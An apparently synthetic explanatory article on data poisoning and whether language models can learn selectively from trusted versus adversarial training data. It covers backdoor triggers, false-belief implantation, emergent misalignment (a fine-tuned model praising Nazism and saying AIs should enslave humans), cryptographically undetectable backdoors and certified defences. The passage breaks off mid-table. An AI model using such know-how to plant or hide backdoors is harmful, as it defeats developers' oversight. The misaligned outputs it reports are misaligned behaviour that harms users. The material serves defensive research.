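# Can a model learn from trustworthy training data and not from adversarial data?

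## What learning selectively would mean

A large language model learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers first pretrain it, training it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations, medical questions or computer code. At either stage, some of the examples may come from an adversary, someone who wants the model to go wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned example is one that an adversary has placed or altered to change what the trained model does. A clean example is one that no adversary has touched, though it may still be wrong.

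An adversary can add text to pretraining data without breaking into anything. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can do this through public discussion interfaces on web pages, so even a page on a reputable site may contain text written by anyone.

A model that learned selectively would learn the wanted behaviour from a dataset that mixes trustworthy and adversarial data, without also learning the unwanted behaviour. Ordinary training does not do this. Developers can make training partly selective if they know something about the bad data beforehand, such as the trait it would teach, or if they have a small collection of examples known to be sound, called a trusted set. No known method works against every adversary. It is less clear whether a model can discount a bad source by itself.

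### One training step

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model does on an example. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, Jurafsky and Martin calculate a loss of 0.36 for a model that gave the correct label a probability of 0.70, and 1.2 for one that gave it 0.30. For a language model, the "correct answer" is whatever word comes next in the training text, even if an adversary wrote that text.

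The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight (each adjustable number in the model), and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Usually it does so for a batch of examples at once, and the textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the rule for averaging them. In simplified notation:

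new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × (sum of the b examples' gradients)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and b is the number of examples in the batch. Each example has a weight of 1/b.

For example, a tiny model might judge whether a product review is favourable (label 1) or unfavourable (label 0). It has three weights, for praise, complaints and the unusual word "zephyr". They all start at zero, so the model gives every review a 0.5 probability of being favourable. Three of its four training reviews are sound. An adversary wrote the fourth, a complaint that contains "zephyr" but is labelled "favourable". In this kind of model, the slope for each weight is the prediction minus the label, times the feature.

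| Review | Praise | Complaint | "zephyr" | Label | Prediction minus label | Slopes for the three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Sound | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| Sound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0, +0.5, 0 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Average | | | | | | −0.25, 0, −0.125 |

With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are 0.25 for praise, 0 for a complaint and 0.125 for "zephyr". The poisoned review has exactly cancelled the sound complaint's effect on the complaint weight. If the batch had held only the three sound reviews, the weights would have been 0.33, −0.17 and 0. A second step on the same four reviews moves the complaint weight just below zero and raises the "zephyr" weight to 0.24. Further steps move both weights in the same directions, because that improves the fit to all four reviews. The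 model ends up counting a complaint against the product unless the review contains "zephyr".

The calculation uses predictions, labels, features and a learning rate, but has no term for who wrote a review or why. A language model has billions of weights and this model has three, but the basic rule is the same.

### What an adversary may want

Adversarial data may be intended to instil a false belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on text that included Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts, which made up under 2% of the text, said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests,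 compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

The attack success rate, here 15 in 36, is the share of test inputs on which a model shows the behaviour the adversary wanted. It depends heavily on the test. Tian and Rizoiu also taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but in a guessing game that turned their yes-or-no answers into a choice of city, the choice was the false capital between 2.7% and 21.3% of the time.

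Training can also instil false beliefs that withstand challenge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents built around a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The belief usually survived four rounds of argument with a second model. Claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, held up less well. Ordinary training is therefore selective in a weak sense, but it favours plausible claims, and a competent adversary can make false claims plausible.

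A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as the word "zephyr" in the example above. NIST dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then misread any image with the patch. In text, the trigger can be a name or a phrase. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor, and researchers have to measure its success rate on inputs that contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) identifies pretraining as a particular concern because an outsider can implant lasting behaviour just by placing text on the web. Earlier work it cites found that poisoning a small fraction of the pretraining text was enough, and that the behaviour survived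 later fine-tuning.

The adversary may instead want to change the model's character as a whole. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning, and the rate for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content. They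 could also make the misalignment depend on a trigger, so an adversary can combine a change of character with a backdoor.

An adversary who only wants to make the model worse overall is easier to detect because, as NIST notes, general damage usually shows up in standard performance metrics.

Subliminal learning differs from the cases so far, in which a careful reader could in principle find something wrong in the data. It passes a trait from one model to another through generated data that has no visible connection with the trait. For example, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile, and it vanished when fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Where it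 does occur, a filter that checks the numbers for harmful content would find none.

### Where selection can happen

The update rule gives every example the same share, 1/b, and there are four places where something could make the outcome less equal.

Developers can remove suspect examples before training. NIST describes an early method that tests each example and drops it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This catches examples that do general damage, but it can miss backdoors, which don't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Removal also works better when more of the data is poisoned, so a stealthy adversary has reason to use little poison. Selecting well-written examples doesn't help much either. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that benign-looking samples can pass content inspection and still undermine a model's safety.

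Or they can keep everything and give suspect examples less weight during training. One family of methods drops the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that the model will fit bad data poorly. In the review example, the loss after the first step is 0.63 on the poisoned review and 0.69 on the sound complaint, so this rule would drop the sound complaint. A toy example is weak evidence, but Wang and Luan (2026), in their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, judge most real defences used during training largely ineffective against poison that has correct labels or looks statistically ordinary.

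Another approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the examples and their weights alone and changes what the model learns from them. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the instruction and show it less when the instruction is absent. The person writing the instruction has to know which trait to name.

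Finally, the model might learn less from some sources. The update rule allows this because the gradient depends on what the model already predicts. In principle, a model that had come to expect falsehoods from one website could treat a new claim there as a fact about the website and hardly change its view of the world. Differential learning is a measured gap between how much a model learns from trustworthy examples and how much it learns from adversarial ones. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, when training texts conflict, models favor claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy, although an adversary can make a source look trustworthy.

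Repairing a model after training is different from learning selectively, because the model has already learned from the adversarial data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, sorts defences by stage and includes a group that detects or corrects poisoned models after training.

### What "trustworthy" can mean

People call data trustworthy for at least four reasons: the source is reliable, the content is true, the author meant no harm, or training on it does no harm. These usually go together, and it is easy to confuse one with another.

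Data from a trustworthy source can still have unintended effects on a model. Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) is a respected book, written without adversarial intent, that contains 208 American bird names people no longer use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts and extends earlier work in which GPT-4.1, fine-tuned to give these names when a user asks for a bird, took on a broad 19th-century persona. This data would pass a check on its source and a check for malice. A fact-checker might mark the names as out of date, but the persona can be found only by training a model and examining its behavior.

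Labeling examples as poisoned or clean sorts them by intent. This suits experimenters, who know which examples they planted, but it doesn't answer the other three questions. The bird names in Audubon's book are clean, yet they have a side effect that few developers would want. Whether an example is harmless also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues found that the same poisoned examples can have little effect alone but create a backdoor when combined with clean examples.

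### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs show what a defender would have to assume. NIST reports a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For instance, "Zephyr" might be a model name that turns up in ironic rave reviews. How often real data meet a proof's assumptions has to be tested empirically.

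Some researchers measure training speed, because if models learned poisoned examples faster or slower than clean ones, a defender could use the difference to detect them. Others test filters by counting how many poisoned examples they catch and how many clean ones they discard. Those results apply only to the attacks tested, which matters because an attacker can design new ones to get past a specific defence. In the related field of attacks on trained models, NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences this way.

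Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples that contributed to it. It often uses influence functions, which estimate how the behaviour would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training. Researchers can test the estimate by removing the identified examples and retraining the model.

Experiments that alter the training come closest to testing selective learning, because they can compare the wanted and unwanted behaviour after training on the same data. Researchers can test whether a model selects on its own by keeping a claim fixed and varying who makes it. Work on hardened models measures how much additional harmful fine-tuning an adversary needs before the hardening fails.

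In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers planted the bad data and know where it is. Studies of real corpora and commercial fine-tuning services have no record of which data is bad, so their results are harder to score, but these are the studies that help estimate how often poisoned data reaches models people use.

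## What can be proved about separating good data from bad

Suppose a developer has 100 measurements of one quantity, with fifty close to 10 and fifty close to 20, and the same spread around each centre. Either the true value is 10 and an adversary made up the readings near 20, or the true value is 20 and the adversary made up the readings near 10. The data are the same in both cases, so any method of analysis picks 10 with the same probability p in both. It is then right with probability p in the first case and at most 1 − p in the second. At least one of these is no more than 1/2, so no method can guarantee being right more than half the time.

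*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives this symmetry as the reason learning seems impossible once half the data may be adversarial. Faster computers would not help, and neither would more data from the same mixture, since the adversary could keep matching the sound readings. If only a quarter of the readings are sound, the adversary can build three rival clusters instead of one.

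A developer who knows that most of the readings are sound can tell which cluster to trust. If 60 readings are near 10 and 40 are near 20, only the cluster near 10 is big enough to contain all the sound ones. Charikar and colleagues prove that when more than half the data is sound, an algorithm can estimate a mean to within a constant multiple of the sound data's spread, whatever the remaining points are.

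But a majority over the whole dataset gives little protection on questions that few examples address. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, prove a form of the symmetry argument that applies even when the adversary changes far less than half of the data. For example, a dataset might contain answers to a million medical questions, including 1,000 that correctly say two particular drugs are safe together. An adversary who changes those 1,000 answers to "unsafe", which is 0.1% of the data, produces the same dataset that would exist if the drugs were dangerous. In general, the share of data the adversary must change equals the total variation distance between the two possible sources of data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

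Wang and colleagues conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. They prove this for a few simple problems, but it remains unproved for realistic tasks. In one of the simple problems, the facts are unrelated and a learner can only memorise them. With 10,000 such facts and a million training examples, each fact appears about 100 times, so roughly 100 changes are enough to defeat any defence on one fact.

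### A short list, or a few trusted examples

Charikar and colleagues study two ways around the symmetry. One is to let the algorithm return several answers. A problem is list-decodably solvable, with list length m and error t, if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within t of the truth. For the readings above, the list would contain 10 and 20.

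A short list of candidate answers can be enough even when an adversary controls most of the data and can place it anywhere. Adversarial points that resemble the sound data can shift the estimate only a little, while points that would shift it a lot look different enough for an algorithm to separate them into their own cluster. If a share α of the data is sound, with α at or below one half, the best answer on the list misses the true mean by about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the sound data. With a quarter of the data sound, that is about 2σ.

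The other way around the problem is to use a little outside information. In the semi-verified model, an unknown share of the data comes from the true source and the rest may be anything, but the learner also receives a few verified points known to come from the true source. If the candidate answers are 10 and 20, one verified reading of 10.4 would settle the choice. To choose among m candidates, a learner needs on the order of log m verified points, because each new point reduces the chance that a given wrong answer still looks best. Doubling the number of candidates therefore requires only a few more verified points.

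Each of the two models can be converted into the other. A developer with no verified points can pick three at random and treat them as verified. If a quarter of the data is sound, all three will be sound about one time in 64. Repeating this with a few hundred triples yields a list of answers that very probably includes a good one.

The share of reliable sources can be tiny if each source supplies enough data. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers reviewers who each give a yes-or-no verdict on r randomly chosen items. If reliable reviewers make no mistakes, the method recovers nearly all the true verdicts whenever their share exceeds 1 in 2^r, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten items each. With two items each, a pair of items has four possible patterns of verdicts. If more than a quarter of reviewers are reliable, the true pattern always gets more than a quarter of the votes, and at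 least one other pattern must get no more than a quarter, so the learner can rule that one out. Doing this for every pair leaves only a few overall solutions that differ much, and the learner can choose among them using a fixed number of verified items, regardless of the total number of items. At or below the threshold, the unreliable reviewers can make all patterns equally common, so that the dataset holds no information about the true verdicts. The method also needs a number of reviewers that grows like the number of items raised to the power r, which is 10^20 for 100 items and ten verdicts each.

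Until recently, list-decodable methods returned answers that were only roughly right. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can buy accuracy. Their result covers the mean of bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To get one answer within t of the truth, the list needs a length of about

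exp(C × (log 1/α)² / t²)

where C is a constant, and they prove that no method can do much better. The length does not depend on how many dimensions the data has. It does depend heavily on t. With a quarter of the data sound and C set to 1, an error of 1 needs about seven answers, and an error of 0.1 needs a list whose length is a number of more than 80 digits.

Even so, picking from such a list takes few verified points, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In the same example, it takes about 19,000, again ignoring constants, whether the data has a thousand dimensions or a million. Learning from verified points alone would take about 100 million in a million dimensions. However, the theorem by Chen and colleagues requires an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so it shows what is possible in principle but is not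 a practical way to achieve small errors.

None of these theorems covers a language model. The general result of Charikar and colleagues applies to convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. The small model of product reviews in the previous section has a convex loss, but a large neural network does not. The logic still carries over, in that a small trusted set can decide between equally plausible answers when no amount of untrusted data can. Experiments that select training data by comparing it with a trusted set have to test whether this works for language models in practice.

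### Backdoors and ordinary features

An adversary can plant a backdoor with a small group of examples that connects an unusual feature with an unusual output, without controlling most of the data. Honest datasets also contain many such groups.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrated how a trigger planted by an adversary can have the same effect as a feature that occurs naturally in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat", which was still correct. Models trained on the collection then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They would have done the same if the cats in the original photographs had happened to wear hats. Models can also learn triggers from unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a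 picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and earlier work cited in the paper found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, another image collection.

The paper concludes that detecting backdoors is ill-defined without such assumptions. NIST reports this result as a proof, but the paper argues for it from examples. The reasoning is still the same as with the two clusters, because the same dataset could have been produced in two different ways, and nothing in it shows which one occurred.

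Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Many assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations. Others assume that the trigger has a certain size or shape, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Defences with guarantees assume that the features a model needs appear in more examples than the adversary can plant. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it, and practical filters have the same weakness. The hats, for example, violate the assumption about size and shape.

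Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average performance on examples that have a certain feature when exactly k other training examples have it too. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example with the feature helps. A picture of a rare breed of dog helps a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it hardly matters. The formal assumption is that, among features that appear in equally many examples, the trigger has the greatest strength by some margin. This ties the assumption to the attacker's aim, because a backdoor that works must at some point have gained a lot from additional examples. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and a defence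 would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, training 100,000 models for each. They used these models to estimate how much each training image affected the output on every other image, then searched for the group of images that supported one another most. They removed the images with the highest scores, in most cases the top 10%, and retrained. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. After removal and retraining, it was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

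The assumption failed at first in one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data. Models trained on half the images had already fully learned the backdoor, so more poisoned examples made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random subsets fixed this, but a defender who does not know which images are poisoned would find the problem harder to notice. The method also discards a lot of sound data. When the adversary had poisoned 1.5% of the images and the defence removed 10%, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. If nobody had planted a backdoor, the strongest feature would be a natural one, and the method would remove examples of it.

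### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, leave training data out and ask when a defender can catch a backdoor in a finished model. They set this up as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
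3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at the trigger, and on at most a small share s of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can run it on other inputs. The random trigger matters because an attacker who could choose it in advance could start with a function that already treats one input oddly, then "backdoor" it by moving the odd behavior to another input. The two cases would look exactly alike to the defender.

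If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender's chance of losing is proportional to d × s, up to a maximum of one half, which it can achieve by guessing. So the defender almost always wins if s is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise may do no better than guess. The number of examples needed to learn the class also depends on d, so in this sense defence is exactly as hard as learning.

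The defender's winning strategy is to draw a small sample of inputs, label them with the suspect function, train a new function on them, and check what it predicts for the suspect input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, a small sample will usually miss it, and the new function will give the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the suspect input, that input is probably a trigger.

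That strategy can take exponential time. For defenders limited to reasonable (polynomial) time, Christiano and colleagues prove that every class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. They use an artificial example to prove that the reverse is false, and they have not found a natural class that is efficient to defend but not to learn. In one natural case, decision trees of limited size with uniformly random inputs, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf that changes the answer for very few inputs must come after many questions, and random inputs seldom reach such a leaf in a tree of limited size. The defender can therefore count the questions between the start of the tree and the leaf that the suspect input reaches.

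For a rich enough class of functions, an efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses circuits, which can express any efficient computation. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a version of the key that works on every other input and programs in the opposite answer for the trigger. The attacker then scrambles the program with an obfuscator, a tool that hides which of several equivalent programs it started from. Even with the code and the suspect input, the defender cannot do noticeably better than guess.

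### How poisoning differs from the game

In the game, the attacker writes the function directly, whereas an adversary who poisons data can only supply examples and hope that training produces it. Someone filtering a dataset also has to find bad examples before a model exists, while the defender in the game examines one input to a finished model. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, and they note that access to the training data might reveal it.

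Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, states this difference as a theorem. It covers cases where the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, could run the same training and learn it too. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

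Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the theorem. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined whether it was a trigger. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender's model reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of chance, for both attacker and defender, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

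This result helps defenders, but only if they have labelled examples of the trigger at work, and an adversary who keeps triggers rare can make those very hard to get. Kaneko tried to produce them automatically with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well enough when the trigger consisted of up to eight phrases that all had to appear, but mostly failed at ten. The theorem is also about reconstructing a known backdoor, so it does not help defenders find out whether a model has one.

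The guarantee no longer holds if the adversary controls more than the data, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in some networks even when the data is clean. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this for certain simple kinds of network in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A firm hired to train a bank's loan-approval model, for example, could follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tamper only with the random numbers used in training, and leave a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with access to the weights and the data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to a large class of deep networks and strengthen it. In their construction, the honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would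 not help to tell them apart.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A defender can also limit the effect of any small number of bad examples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. All k models vote on each input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

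Suppose that 100 models vote, 60 for "safe" and 40 for "unsafe". In the worst case, each poisoned example takes over one model and moves its vote from "safe" to "unsafe", which narrows the margin by two. Nine poisoned examples leave 51 votes against 49, and "safe" still wins. Ten produce a tie at 50, which "safe" survives only if the rule for ties favours it. The general formula is

examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

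with one vote taken off the margin if ties go to the runner-up. So the vote tolerates ten insertions or nine. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and inserting another, and may affect two models, so the same vote tolerates only five alterations or four.

A developer can also apply the guarantee to a dataset that the adversary may already have poisoned, which is the only dataset the developer has. If the vote on that dataset tolerates ten changes, and the adversary added no more than ten examples, then the answer is the same as it would have been without them. The answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether the added examples changed it.

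How much poison this tolerates depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On the harder CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine. If the adversary could change only labels, they could guarantee the same share against over 300 changes, because all the models could then safely share the unlabelled pictures.

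Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb explains the difference. Each part of the training set must be large enough to teach a model the task. If that takes 1,000 examples, a training set of 50,000 supports 50 models, and even a unanimous vote tolerates no more than 25 poisoned examples. If their conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the amount of poison tolerated on CIFAR-10, and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, just by adding slightly altered copies of each model's training images, with no loss of accuracy.

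Later work strengthens these guarantees. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, do so by letting the parts overlap. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that one changed label is enough to corrupt a model. It instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, which so far is possible only for very wide networks, and gets stronger guarantees with notably few parts.

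Text raises a further problem, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and changing one token affects all that follow. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by having the models vote on each token or on whole phrases. They also distinguish a guarantee that the output will not change from a guarantee that it will not become a particular harmful output. In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a model with a billion weights. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor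 took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Guarantees for free-form text were much weaker. With 20 copies trained on human preferences between answers, a plain vote could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. In practice, voting helped against far more poisoning than any 20-way vote can provably withstand. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting cut the success rate of one attack from 48.9% to 5.7%.

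All of these copies started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be present in every copy. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean pretraining hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the text.

### Limiting the effect of each example

Differential privacy began as a way to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. The same property limits poisoning. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

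P(training on one dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the other gives a model in S)

If ε is 0.1, one poisoned example can multiply the chance that training produces a model with a particular backdoor by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

Adding k poisoned examples to a clean dataset takes k steps, and the bound applies to each one. Each step can multiply the probability of a backdoored model by at most e^ε, so k steps can multiply it by at most e^(kε). If that probability is 0.1% without any poison, the guarantee weakens as follows:

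| Poisoned examples | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance of a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 70 | 1,097 | no limit |

At ε = 1, a looser setting, seven poisoned examples are enough to make the bound useless. Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which also allows a small probability δ that the bound fails. This allowed probability also grows with the number of poisoned examples. When the bound is useless, an attack may still fail, but the proof no longer rules out its success.

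The usual way to train a neural network privately is to shorten any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and add random noise to the sum of the gradients. In the review model of the previous section, the poisoned review has a gradient of length 0.71 because it contains both a complaint and the word "zephyr", while the sound reviews have gradients of length 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, the poisoned review no longer cancels the sound complaint completely. After one step, the complaint weight is −0.04 instead of 0, and the "zephyr" weight is 0.09 instead of 0.125.

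The limit applies only to the length of the gradient, so it does not select for honest examples. It would shorten the gradient of an honest complaint with an unusual word in the same way. Training then adds noise. If the noise's standard deviation equals the length limit, it moves each weight at random by about 0.125 for this batch of four, which is more than either of those two effects. Larger batches dilute the noise, so a lesson that many examples share can stand out from it, but one that only a few share may not.

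### Whether equal limits are selective

Both methods make a model learn what many examples support and mostly ignore what only a few support. This produces selective learning if the wanted behaviour is common in the data and the adversary's is rare. Neither method uses information about whether an example is sound, so swapping the words "sound" and "poisoned" in a description of the dataset would not change what either method does.

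The guarantee also limits what a model can learn from rare but legitimate data. If ten inserted examples can't change the answer from "safe" to "unsafe", then ten accurate reports of a newly discovered danger can't change it either. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, ten accurate reports can raise the chance that the model learns of the danger by a factor of at most 2.72, and the same limit applies to ten false ones. A developer can't tighten the limit on false reports without also tightening it on accurate ones.

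Voting allows one apparent exception. Suppose that five of 100 models have seen an obscure fact and the other 95 guess, scattering their votes so widely that no wrong answer gets more than two. The fact wins with five votes, but its margin of three tolerates only one poisoned example, so voting can keep the rare fact only with almost no protection against poisoning.

How much this harms a model depends on how many rare things it needs to know. Khaddaj and colleagues point to evidence that many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few training examples. They say this is why partition voting, if it is to stay accurate, can guarantee protection only against small amounts of poison. The problem is probably worse for language models than for image classifiers, since people ask language models about obscure diseases, minor languages and little-used software. To keep ten true reports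 and reject ten false ones, a method needs something that distinguishes them, such as a trusted set, a record of who wrote what, or a difference in how models learn the two.

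## Do models learn poisoned examples at a different speed?

If a model learned poisoned examples noticeably faster or slower than clean ones, a developer could find them by watching the loss, without needing a trusted set or a record of who wrote each example. In older experiments, networks fit random mistakes slowly and simple backdoors quickly, but pretrained language models often learn the backdoor last.

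### Two older findings

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on random labels or random pixels. In one test, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real images, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong across these runs. With random data, examples differed much less in difficulty. Networks also took longer to fit noisy data. They concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

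Thousands of correctly labelled cats push the weights in similar directions. A dog mislabelled "cat" and a lorry mislabelled "frog" have little in common, so the network has to memorise each one separately. This is the reasoning behind low-loss selection, which drops high-loss examples. If a developer expects 20% of the labels to be wrong, they can train on only the 80% of each batch with the lowest loss.

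Backdoored examples all share a pattern, unlike random mistakes. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 images with each of nine backdoor attacks and trained a network from scratch on each poisoned dataset. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones, and for six, the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works poorly or needs many more poisoned examples. Their argument resembles Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

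### One threshold, two kinds of bad data

The two findings call for opposite rules. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 reviews, of which 900 are sound, 50 have randomly flipped labels and 50 contain a trigger and the attacker's label. After a little training from scratch, the losses might look like this:

| Reviews | Number | Probability given to the label | Loss | Drop losses above 1 | Drop losses below 0.1 |
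|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy | 90 | 0.97 | 0.03 | kept | removed |
| Sound, ordinary | 720 | 0.70 | 0.36 | kept | kept |
| Sound, unusual | 90 | 0.25 | 1.39 | removed | kept |
| Flipped label | 50 | 0.20 | 1.61 | removed | kept |
| Backdoored | 50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | kept | removed |

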